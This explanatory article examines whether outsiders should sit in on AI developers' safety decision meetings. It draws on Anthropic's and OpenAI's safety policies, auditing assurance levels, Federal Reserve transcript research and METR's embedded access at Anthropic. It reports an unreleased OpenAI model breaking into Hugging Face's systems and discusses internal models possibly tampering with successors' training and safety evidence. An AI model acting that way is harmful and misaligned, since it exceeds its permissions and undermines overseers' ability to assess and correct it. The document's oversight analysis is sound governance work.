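# Outside observers in AI developers' internal safety meetings

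## Who decides on safety inside an AI company, and who could watch?

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Before such a company trains a model further, lets its staff work with it or sells access to it, the company's own people have to judge whether the model could do serious damage, for instance by helping a small group make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. They do this mostly in private, and the public learns of their judgement afterwards from documents the company writes. One proposal would let an outsider sit in while they make it.

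A safety decision meeting here means one in which a developer's staff, executives or directors decide, or advise on, whether a model's risks are acceptable. An observer is someone from outside the company who may attend a meeting but has no vote.

AI companies largely write their own rules for these decisions. In 2023, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed that developers write down in advance how they would look for severe risks and what they would do if they found them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025. All twelve policies included some form of internal or external oversight, nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. California now requires large developers to publish and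 follow such a framework, though each company still writes its own.

### Four decisions in the life of a model

Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection. Later they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour succeeded. The model's abilities grow during a training run, so the earliest decision is whether to continue the run at all. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of its April 2025 safety policy, defines two levels of dangerous capability: "High", where a model could widen existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", where it could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

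OpenAI had to take this kind of decision in August 2026, when it paused two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. This came after the company concluded that a coming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level in cybersecurity, and after a different unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes full safety cases as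 something it is building towards, so some of its training runs may still proceed without one.

A developer's own staff usually work with a new model before any customer does, and they may give it access to code, experiments and computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats this internal use as a danger in its own right, because a model inside an AI company could tamper with the training of its successors and with the evidence staff use to judge whether it is safe. Outsiders are unlikely to notice the decision to begin internal use, because there is no product launch. Anthropic commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks of this kind well beyond those it has already analysed in public. The 30 days start at that determination, which may come some time after staff began using the model.

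The decision the public knows best is whether to release a model. The company tests for dangerous capabilities, asks experts to try to defeat the safeguards, and weighs the results, which often leave room for argument. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a February update that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document for regulators and the public, likewise describes the finding that a model has or has not reached a threshold as a holistic judgement on all the available evidence. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later get more out of the model, and it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold only because it could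 not show otherwise. This reliance on judgement is much of the case for observers, because an outsider could simply read the test scores if they settled the matter.

The last decision is how to respond when something goes wrong. Under the incident plan OpenAI describes, staff first establish whether an event counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is. They then investigate and contain it, look for the root cause, and work out whether the law requires the company to report it. An employee, a user, a journalist or an automated monitor may raise the alarm. The right to attend scheduled meetings would probably help an observer least here, because staff will not wait for the next meeting before acting.

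### Who advises and who signs

Anthropic organises its decisions around the Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of its models that it publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and the company collects criticism from other staff and usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development or deployment go ahead. The officer, a member of staff, oversees the policy, approves the relevant training and release decisions, and makes judgement calls where the policy is unclear. After approving a report, the two send it, with their decision and the internal criticism, to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part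 of the board.

The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. They must approve it only when a marginal risk argument plays a major role, meaning that Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to the risk other developers would create anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy's February 2026 rewrite, describes this as an additional oversight commitment for special cases. The procedure does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role, and the chief executive and the officer are best placed to frame it.

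Under Anthropic's procedure, people pass documents to one another, and no step requires a meeting. A right to sit in on safety decision meetings would therefore mean little unless the company also agreed to hold such meetings, or to count the conversation between the chief executive and the officer as one.

The policy does give outside reviewers a role, mostly after the decision. Anthropic commits to sending them the Risk Report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes that reviews will eventually be complete before the board and the Trust consider the report, and says it may require this later. The Trust can also request an outside review of all or part of a report, and that review may stay private. Anthropic added that power in April 2026, along with the Trust's right to approve the choice of reviewers. The full review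 process is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted the report so heavily that a reader of the public version could not judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable once it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which means either that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation is a plausible cause.

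Anthropic may already have met that threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that, by 10 November 2026 at the latest, Anthropic had changed the wording in its stock market listing filing from "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated AI development to "has met" it. The article deserves caution because it is a second-hand account, drafted by an AI system under a human editor. If it is right, heavy redaction of a report on such a model would now be enough to make a full outside review compulsory.

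OpenAI separates advice from decisions more sharply. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from several departments, reviews whether safeguards are sufficient. The group's recommendations, as OpenAI describes them, range from approving a deployment to asking for more tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership can accept or reject them, and the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit parent, oversees leadership's decisions. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also exercise oversight for European purposes. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article from April 2025, noted that OpenAI had not named the advisory group's members in its framework. It also reported that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, had become chair of the board committee and that Sam Altman, the chief executive,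 had left it.

These arrangements were changing through 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. In the same week Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a dispute over the staff behind the framework. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI answered that the team remained. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The board committee keeps its oversight, and decisions may go to the Safety Advisory Group, but an observer with a seat only in that group would miss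 any decisions that did not.

Google DeepMind works from its Frontier Safety Framework, which METR examined in version 3.0. The framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. There are separate levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its makers did not intend. METR lists the framework among those that set conditions for halting both development and deployment, and that include provisions on oversight. Such provisions can range from a committee with real power to a promise to consult, so an outsider cannot tell from METR's listing whose meeting to ask to join.

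Anthropic and OpenAI both commit to writing down their reasons, which is different from keeping minutes. OpenAI documents its justification for accepting a model's risk, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate it. Anthropic explains in its Risk Report why it believes the benefits justify the risks, and shares an unredacted copy with at least 200 employees. If staff started using a risky model between two reports, the next report has to cover how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedure. These records show a later reader the argument that prevailed. They are less likely to preserve a doubt that somebody raised and then dropped, although Anthropic's board and Trust do receive the internal criticism along with the report.

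### The outsiders who might attend

Several sorts of people could fill an observer's chair, and they arrive with different mandates.

| Outsider | What opens the door | What the person wants to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | A contract with the company, or a law that obliges it to have an audit | Whether the company's claims or procedures meet a standard |
| Embedded evaluator | An agreement with the company for a period of work inside it | How models, safeguards and staff behave in practice |
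| Government official | A statute, or an agreement with a public authority | Whether the company obeys the law and whether the public is in danger |
| Monitor | A court order or a settlement | Whether the company does what the order or settlement demands |
| Investor's board observer | The terms of an investment | Whether the investment is safe and likely to grow |

An auditor can do a good deal without attending meetings. Anthropic's policy includes two examples, external review and a yearly procedural check. Anthropic describes the external reviewers as reading a report and asking follow-up questions. The yearly check covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was sensible, so a dated approval may be all the evidence an auditor needs.

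An embedded evaluator has a desk, some access to internal systems and the chance to talk to staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had such evaluators since autumn 2026. This access does not automatically extend to internal safety meetings, so an evaluator might spend months testing a model without hearing the executives discuss the results.

An official differs from both in having public authority, whether from a statute or from an agreement such as those between OpenAI and state attorneys general. An official who hears of a violation may be able, or even obliged, to act on it, and staff will choose their words with this in mind. A monitor's remit is narrower because a court or settlement creates the role to correct a particular failing. For example, a court-appointed monitor who checks a company's security practices has no obvious reason to attend a debate about biological weapons.

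An investor's board observer would fail Anthropic's test for external reviewers, which excludes any organisation with a financial interest in the company, but the role is still a useful example. Companies in many industries let an investor's representative listen to confidential board discussions without a vote, under a contract that sets out what the person may pass on. Confidentiality is therefore a reason to write careful terms, but only a weak reason to exclude outsiders altogether.

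The idea of placing an outside observer inside an AI developer predates the arrangements of 2026. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, critics asked online why the company had not committed itself to strong outside audits. An Anthropic employee replied that no third party was then able to perform one. Someone writing for METR disagreed in part, saying that METR was short of staff and could not promise every developer a thorough evaluation at short notice, but that the bigger obstacle was companies' willingness to share access and information. The writer said this was especially true of less labour-intensive help, such as commenting on a draft policy, working through a checklist of good practice, or having an embedded METR employee observe the company's processes. Observation was thus presented as a modest substitute for full testing while testers were scarce.

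### From reading minutes to casting a vote

What an observer can accomplish depends on how much they are allowed to participate. Suppose a team reports to a release meeting that a model failed most of its tests for dangerous biological knowledge, but two tests gave unclear results.

At the weakest level, the outsider reads the minutes a week later. This takes little effort from the company and doesn't disturb the discussion. But the outsider depends entirely on the person who wrote the minutes, and "the group discussed two inconclusive tests" could describe an hour of argument or a single remark. Someone listening live would know which it was, and could also notice if the biologist who ran the tests was absent.

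An observer who can only listen may still misunderstand. Perhaps the two tests were unclear because of a software fault that everyone else already knew about. Letting the observer ask questions solves this, but it also gives the observer some influence over the result. If the observer asks whether anyone repeated the tests with the safeguards switched off, and the team spends a week doing so, the observer has in effect delayed a release. The company can still ignore the question, and it still makes the decision.

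The right to record an objection goes a step further, letting the observer put in the file a written statement that the evidence does not support release. The executives can still go ahead, but they can no longer say that nobody warned them, and a director, regulator or court may read the file later. However, once an observer can object, a meeting that passes without an objection starts to look like one the observer approved, and the company has an interest in describing it that way. An observer with this right therefore needs a written rule that silence does not count as approval.

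Giving an outside observer a vote makes them one of the decision-makers. If they vote for a release and the model then causes harm, they have a reputation to protect and perhaps a legal claim to answer. If they are asked six months later whether the decision was sound, they will be reviewing their own work. Voting against the release does not restore their independence, because they have still accepted a process in which the majority decides, and the company can truthfully say that its safety body included outsiders. If the vote comes with a board seat, company law adds duties of loyalty to the company, which are hard to reconcile with a mandate to report on it.

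An observer without a vote can be ignored, so people who care about catastrophic risk have a fair argument for giving some body outside management the power to stop a release. It does not follow that the observer should hold that power. Anthropic already gives such a power to its Trust when a marginal risk argument plays a major role. If the trustees approve a report on those grounds and the argument later proves wrong, they will be defending their own decision, and somebody who had no vote will have to examine how they reached it.

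## What does an observer learn in the room, and what does being watched change?

Anyone who wants to check how an AI company reached a safety decision has to begin with documents the company wrote. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that every leading developer let outside evaluators work inside it, with access much like an employee's, to verify that it keeps to its own safety practices. Anthropic's published reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes in the essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a spot Ball (2026) picked out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

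A company can leave something out of its report without meaning to deceive anyone, because the writer may consider a doubt closed if somebody raised it and then dropped it. An outside reviewer can confirm that every statement in the report is true and never learn about the doubt. An observer who was in the room has their own account of what people raised and can compare the report with it.

Minutes narrow this gap without closing it. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, shows how much a formal record can miss, because it has published word-for-word transcripts of its old meetings. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates. Nineteen officials join the discussion and twelve of them vote. Meade (2005) went through the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each official, when speaking, agreed with the chairman's proposal. Voting members gave 728 opinions on the interest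 rate, and 11.8% of these disagreed with the chairman. On the "bias", the committee's signal about which way it might move next, 19.1% of voting members' opinions disagreed. Yet the official dissent rate, as Meade reports it, was only 7.5%. Officials without a vote disagreed about the interest rate more often, in 19.3% of their opinions. (The article's abstract puts disagreement on the rate higher, at about 30%, but even the lower figures exceed the official dissent rate.)

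It also matters what people disagree about. The economist Yuriy Gorodnichenko analysed the committee's historical transcripts and found that members seldom disagreed about the data, but held different beliefs about how interest rates affect the economy, which shaped the policies they wanted. Scientists at an AI developer could easily disagree in a similar way. Two of them may accept the same test scores, but one thinks a model that passes 70% of a biology test would help a real attacker, while the other thinks the main obstacle is laboratory skill. A report will list the scores, but it may well present the second scientist's view as the company's, and a reader would not know that anyone had disagreed.

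An observer can also hear whether anybody answered a doubt, but an answer is weak evidence that the doubt affected the decision. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the committee's interest-rate decisions have followed the chair's preferences almost one-for-one, while other members' preferences have had only a weak effect. Discussion still influenced how the committee framed its options and assessed risks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, so it would help an observer to learn what those two wanted before the discussion and whether anything they heard changed their minds.

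Finally, attendance helps an observer judge whether the company followed its written policy. Suppose the policy requires executives to review the results of safeguard tests before they approve a release. The minutes record that the team presented results and the executives approved. An auditor who later checks the dates on the file would probably find nothing wrong, but someone in the room might have noticed that half the results were still missing and that the executives had approved the release on the condition that those results turned out well.

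### Minutes, recordings and private interviews

Having an observer in the room makes the company somewhat uncomfortable and takes a great deal of the observer's time, so it is fair to ask whether a less demanding method would be enough. Reading the minutes is the least demanding, since one person can read a year of them in a few days, and they cover every meeting for which the company kept them.

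Recordings do not depend on a minute-taker's judgement. Meade used transcripts to find the disagreement that the votes left out, so her figures support recording at least as much as attendance. People tend to overlook that an outsider can also choose which recordings to hear after the meetings are over, so participants do not know in advance which meetings to put on a performance for. But someone listening months later cannot ask what a slide showed or raise a problem before the release. Meetings can also go unrecorded if nobody switches the recorder on, and companies will worry that an opponent in a lawsuit might obtain the files.

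Private interviews can bring out what people would not say in front of their managers, but they depend on memory and on the interviewer knowing whom to ask. Employees who remember the dismissals at OpenAI may hold back even in private. Interviews probably work best when combined with attending meetings, because an observer who saw an engineer begin to object and then stop knows whom to interview.

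If a company would agree to only one form of outside observation, recording every meeting and letting an outsider review recordings chosen at random would probably be the best way to catch breaches of policy. A live observer can better understand the discussion and can speak up while there is still time to affect the outcome.

### Access at four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the fullest published scheme for outside access to an AI developer's decisions in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that an auditor has to look at the whole company, not only its models. In their view, an auditor can judge how far to trust everything else by learning who is responsible for what, how staff produce documents and what incentives the writers faced. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. Each level adds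 to the access of the one below.

| Level | Length of the audit | Access to governance and decisions | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Written statements from the company, an organisation chart, interviews with key staff about reporting lines, some information on decisions about the audited system | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Decision records, release checklists and logs of concerns passed upwards; interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff | Early to mid-2026 |
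| 3, high | Several years | Authority to examine any process or decision, interviews with all relevant staff, continuous access to internal communications about safety and security | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independently selected audit teams, with unannounced inspections and interviews at short notice | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

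At the first level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they work mainly from evidence they gather themselves, and they interview staff to learn how decisions are made in practice as well as on paper. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a second-level auditor who might confirm that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. The auditor could confirm this from records and interviews without attending any meetings. A second-level audit would still miss a long-running effort at concealment.

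Auditors at the third level review major decisions about training runs, deployments and exceptions to safety rules as they happen. This could mean sitting in the meeting or reading each file as staff complete it. Attendance is the more natural reading of "full visibility" into decision-making, but a company could argue that it means reading the files.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think the third is very difficult now, and that the table's dates for the third and fourth levels would hold only if significant investment began soon. Much of the difficulty is technical, because a third-level auditor must account for the company's computing power closely enough to rule out a large secret training run, and must monitor the models continuously. But letting an observer sit in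 a meeting needs no new technology, so a company could offer that part of the third level now.

Observing meetings is only part of what an audit at that level involves. An observer who hears a team report that a model failed a test cannot tell from the meeting alone whether the team ran the test properly. Brundage and colleagues guess, with a wide margin of error, that a first-level audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level one $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A single observer would presumably cost much less but could support only much narrower claims.

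### How many meetings are enough?

Few observers could attend everything, so it helps to know what a sample can catch. Imagine that a developer holds 40 safety decision meetings in a year, that 3 of them depart from its written policy, and that an observer attends 10 chosen at random. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k meetings out of n. There are C(40, 10) possible selections, and C(37, 10) of them contain none of the three bad meetings. The chance that the observer attends at least one bad meeting is

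1 − C(37, 10) / C(40, 10) = 1 − (30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.59.

An observer who attends a quarter of the meetings has a 59% chance of being present for a departure. To reach 90%, the observer would have to attend 21 meetings.

The 59% chance assumes that the observer recognises a departure when it happens, that the company has no say in the choice of meetings, and that the departure takes place in a meeting. These assumptions are generous, and the chance falls quickly if any of them fails.

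| What changes | Chance of noticing at least one departure |
|---|---|
| Nothing: 10 of 40 meetings at random | 59% |
| The observer recognises only half of the departures witnessed | 33% |
| The company settles one of the three matters privately beforehand | 44% |
| The company settles two of the three privately | 25% |
| The observer picks 10 from a list of 30 "suitable" meetings that includes only one of the three | 33% |
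| The company picks the meetings and avoids all three | 0% |

Private settlement is the hardest of these to prevent, and it can happen without bad faith. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) quotes Laurence Meyer, a former Federal Reserve governor, who described how Alan Greenspan, as chairman, would visit the governors one at a time in the week before a meeting and explain which way he was leaning. Nineteen people with their own views still had to meet afterwards, whereas at an AI company where two people make the final decision, they could settle it in a corridor. An observer who is allowed to attend meetings but not to see the messages and drafts that precede them will miss this. The continuous access to internal communications at the third assurance level would fill much of the gap.

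A clean record from a sample of meetings is also weaker evidence than a company is likely to claim. If 9 of the 40 meetings departed from policy, an observer who attended 10 of them at random would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no departures. If 6 did, the chance would be about 15%.

Someone who reads the minutes of all 40 meetings has the same 59% chance of finding at least one departure as an observer who attends 10, if the minutes of each bad meeting reveal the departure about 26% of the time. A company with honest, detailed minutes would easily meet that standard. Reading all the minutes and attending 10 meetings raises the chance to about 83%, if the two methods succeed or fail independently.

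### When the Federal Reserve learned it had an audience

The main objection to observers is that people who know they are being watched will stop saying what they think. If so, the observer would see a worse meeting than would otherwise have taken place, and their presence might make the decision less safe. The Federal Reserve's transcripts can be used to test a similar claim.

Fed staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members knew about the tapes but believed staff erased them afterwards. Most learned only in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open, that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would leave only "a sterile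 set of bland pronouncements". Researchers can compare what members said when they thought nobody outside would read it with what the same members said once they expected publication.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use this accident as an experiment. In their model, officials want to make the right decision and also want outsiders to think them competent, so they may keep quiet about a doubt that could look foolish in print. Meade and Stasavage tested this idea on the transcripts from 1989 to 1997. In those years Greenspan stated his proposal first, the others responded, and then the committee voted. Meade and Stasavage coded whether each participant disagreed aloud.

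After 1993, members were less likely to challenge Greenspan's proposal, even after Meade and Stasavage accounted for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. As a check, they also looked at votes. The Fed had always published these, so the release of transcripts should not have affected them, and it did not. Members also became less likely to object in discussion and then vote in favour. Meade and Stasavage's summary for general readers gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so it is hard to tell from it how many objections the committee lost.

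Hansen and colleagues used software to sort the words of 149 meetings held under Greenspan into 40 topics. For the 19 members serving at the time of the change, they compared the four years before November 1993 with the four years after. They analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members describe the economy, largely from prepared material. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal and have to think more on the spot.

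In the policy discussion, the average member spoke about 30% more words after the change but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also used 45% more numbers in that discussion, and 53% more in the economic discussion. They seem to have arrived with longer, better-documented speeches and talked less with each other.

These averages might have other causes. The economy changed over those eight years, and the Fed began to edit transcripts lightly after 1993, which could have removed some short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with veterans in the same meetings. Newcomers have more of their reputation still to build, so the prospect of publication ought to affect them more. Each result is how much more a newcomer's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a share of the average before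 1993.

In the economic discussion, newcomers used 48% more numbers by this measure and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests they had prepared more. In the policy discussion, they made 34% fewer statements, asked 52% fewer questions and covered a narrower range of topics. They were also an estimated 3.5% more likely to voice no dissent. Scrutiny seems to have made them both better prepared and more cautious, and the caution showed most when they had to react to their chairman.

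Hansen and colleagues then asked which change mattered more. They measured a member's influence by how much other members later talked about the topics that member had raised. Newcomers gained influence over the next meeting on every version of the measure, and their influence on Greenspan rose by 1.6% to 12.4%, depending on the version. The researchers conclude that better preparation probably outweighed the pressure to conform, but they add that this does not prove that interest-rate decisions improved.

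The evidence that members hid their disagreement is weaker than the evidence that they prepared more and asked fewer questions. The 3.5% comes from software that estimates dissent from the topics a person talks about. When Hansen and colleagues instead used Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded record of dissent, they found no statistically significant difference between newcomers and veterans, although the estimate was in the same direction. The software's result also lost significance when they sorted the words into 70 topics instead of 40. In a simple before-and-after comparison, estimated dissent across the whole committee did not change significantly. Someone who cites the Fed to show that scrutiny silences critics is therefore relying mostly on the earlier study. The fall in questions is still worrying by itself, because a safety meeting depends on people asking whether a test measured what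 its designers think it did.

### A confidential listener is a different audience

The Fed studies are about publication, and an observer bound by confidentiality is a much smaller audience. Before 1993, the committee's members had their livelier discussions with a tape recorder running and in front of staff they trusted to keep quiet. In 1993 they began to expect that politicians, financial markets and possible future employers would read their words. This is some reason to think that people can talk frankly in front of an outsider if they believe the outsider will not repeat who said what.

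There are reasons to be less optimistic about an AI company. The Fed's readers had to wait five years, whereas an observer might report a concern within days and hold up a product that hundreds of colleagues have worked on. An ordinary engineer's job is also less secure than that of a central bank governor, whose full term is 14 years. The engineer may not care much what the observer thinks. The manager across the table, who has just heard a subordinate describe a problem in front of an outsider, probably matters more, and the observer's promise of confidentiality doesn't protect the engineer from the manager's reaction.

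Even a single observer may lead a team to prepare better, provided that the observer knows the subject. A team that expects an expert to ask how it chose its test questions has a reason to find out before the meeting. A government official with no technical background, or an observer who never speaks, would give the team less reason to prepare. Neither Fed study tested an audience of one, so this is inference. Still, a knowledgeable observer who keeps individual remarks confidential seems likely to preserve more of the benefit of being watched than of the harm.

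The Bank of England found a way to separate the two effects. According to Hansen and colleagues, members of its interest-rate committee came to debate freely on the first day of each meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Members therefore have to defend their positions on the record, but can still raise half-formed ideas without having them published. The committees that oversee drug trials also hold some closed sessions.

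If a developer copied this and admitted the observer only to the formal session, the observer would miss the actual argument, and the company would have a respectable reason to settle everything beforehand. It would be better to let the observer hear both sessions but report on them differently. The observer could describe the formal decision in full but give only the gist of the free discussion, for example that two people doubted the biological tests and nobody resolved their doubts. Staff would have to trust the observer to leave out names, and that trust may take several meetings to establish.

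### Present but passive

People may worry too much that an observer will disrupt the meeting and too little that the observer will do nothing. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. NASA, the US space agency, had its own safety organisation, and the investigators expected to find it closely involved at every level of shuttle management. *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, lists where they looked for it, including the review that clears a flight for launch, the team that managed the mission and the team that assessed the foam strike.

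The Columbia investigators found that the shuttle program's safety staff had not properly assessed warning signs and had often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, even when the tools for a fuller assessment were available. SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster* quotes the investigators' description of the safety staff as "present but passive" and says they did not challenge others effectively. It adds that safety contractors in the room where engineers evaluated the mission were only minimally aware of the foam strike. A later NASA review repeated the investigators' judgement that the safety program was "largely silent and ineffective".

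The comparison with an outside observer is imperfect. NASA's safety staff were insiders with a formal responsibility for safety, and their organisation was under intense schedule pressure, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced to an artificial deadline for delivering a part of the International Space Station. An outsider does not depend on the same managers for promotion, and may find it easier to speak. But an outsider is also a guest, knows the company less well, and will often be the least informed person at the table, all of which are reasons to stay quiet. NASA's safety staff attended the right meetings and still contributed little, so a visitor who is only allowed to listen may contribute even less.

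Silence of this sort can also do harm, since others in the room may relax, assuming that somebody is looking after safety. A right to ask questions doesn't solve the problem, because the observer can decline to use it. Requiring the observer to write a note after each meeting might. The company and the observer could agree that the note must list which concerns remain open and what evidence would settle them, or state that there are none. The observer would then have to follow the discussion closely enough to sign the note, and ask when something was unclear. Somebody with authority over the release should have to answer the note in writing, since managers could otherwise ignore it.

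## How close do outside evaluators come to these meetings today?

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Neither appears to have promised that the evaluators could attend safety decision meetings. The evaluators can test models, read some internal documents and talk to some of the staff, and must infer from these how the company reached a decision. For now they can learn much more about how decisions were reached at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

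### Two promises in September

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators whether or not other companies followed. He described a team of outsiders, for example from METR, with ongoing and "employee-like" access. They would check that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models' alignment. Amodei wanted them to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. His larger aim was to get developers to slow down together, and he called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to do so.

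On the same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in his newsletter thezvi. Altman also used the phrase "employee-like access", according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a report from the US network NPR carried by Boise State Public Radio.

It is unclear which employee the evaluator should resemble. An engineer on a risk team can search internal documents and message colleagues, but may never attend the conversation in which the chief executive approves a release. A company could therefore fully keep the promise without letting an evaluator hear that conversation. This would make it harder for the evaluator to verify that the company keeps its commitments, because the easiest way to check whether executives followed a procedure is to watch them do it.

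### What METR can see at Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, on narrower terms. For a 2025 review of the company's pilot report on sabotage by AI models, METR relied partly on non-public evidence supplied by Anthropic: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR therefore depended on the company to hand over the right documents and had to think of the right questions itself.

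On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything, because some details were commercially sensitive, such as those about computing power and training, and others would help malicious actors. Evaluators would see this information and share their evidence and conclusions with the public.

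According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, says the hardware includes work laptops. The French technology site Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

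That encouragement may matter more than the laptops. An outsider can't ask for the file on a disagreement between two scientists about a test without knowing they disagreed, but a colleague might mention it over coffee. Someone with a risk team's access could probably follow a Risk Report through its drafts, notice that a paragraph had disappeared, and ask the person who deleted it why.

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models, meaning the design of the networks. Clubic reports that the company fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but that it generally tries to share such details after an internal check when the stakes justify it. Anthropic has also separated the METR team from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects cannot see the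 team's work.

The exclusion of privileged information probably affects meetings most directly. Companies often have lawyers present when they make decisions that could lead to lawsuits, and communications with a lawyer to seek or give legal advice are usually privileged. An evaluator might therefore see all the test results the executives considered without seeing the legal advice they received about them.

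METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions, but only within narrow categories fixed in advance. These include customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to an earlier Reuters story carried by CNA. METR can publicly object to a redaction it thinks goes too far, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic accepted these terms after talks in which, Reuters reported, it and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

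Including "practices" should allow METR to report it if Anthropic skipped a step in its own release procedure, but METR would first have to find out. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer settled a difficult point between themselves, a team with the same access as risk staff would probably learn of it only when the risk staff did.

### Anthropic's other evaluators

Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest so far. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. Those in the highest tier also get employee-like access, with similar publication rights. According to Clubic, Anthropic starts newer partners on more limited terms while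 it checks whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and has already published a trial review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. A reviewer of one chapter can judge whether its argument is coherent, but has little occasion to ask how the executives weighed that chapter against the rest.

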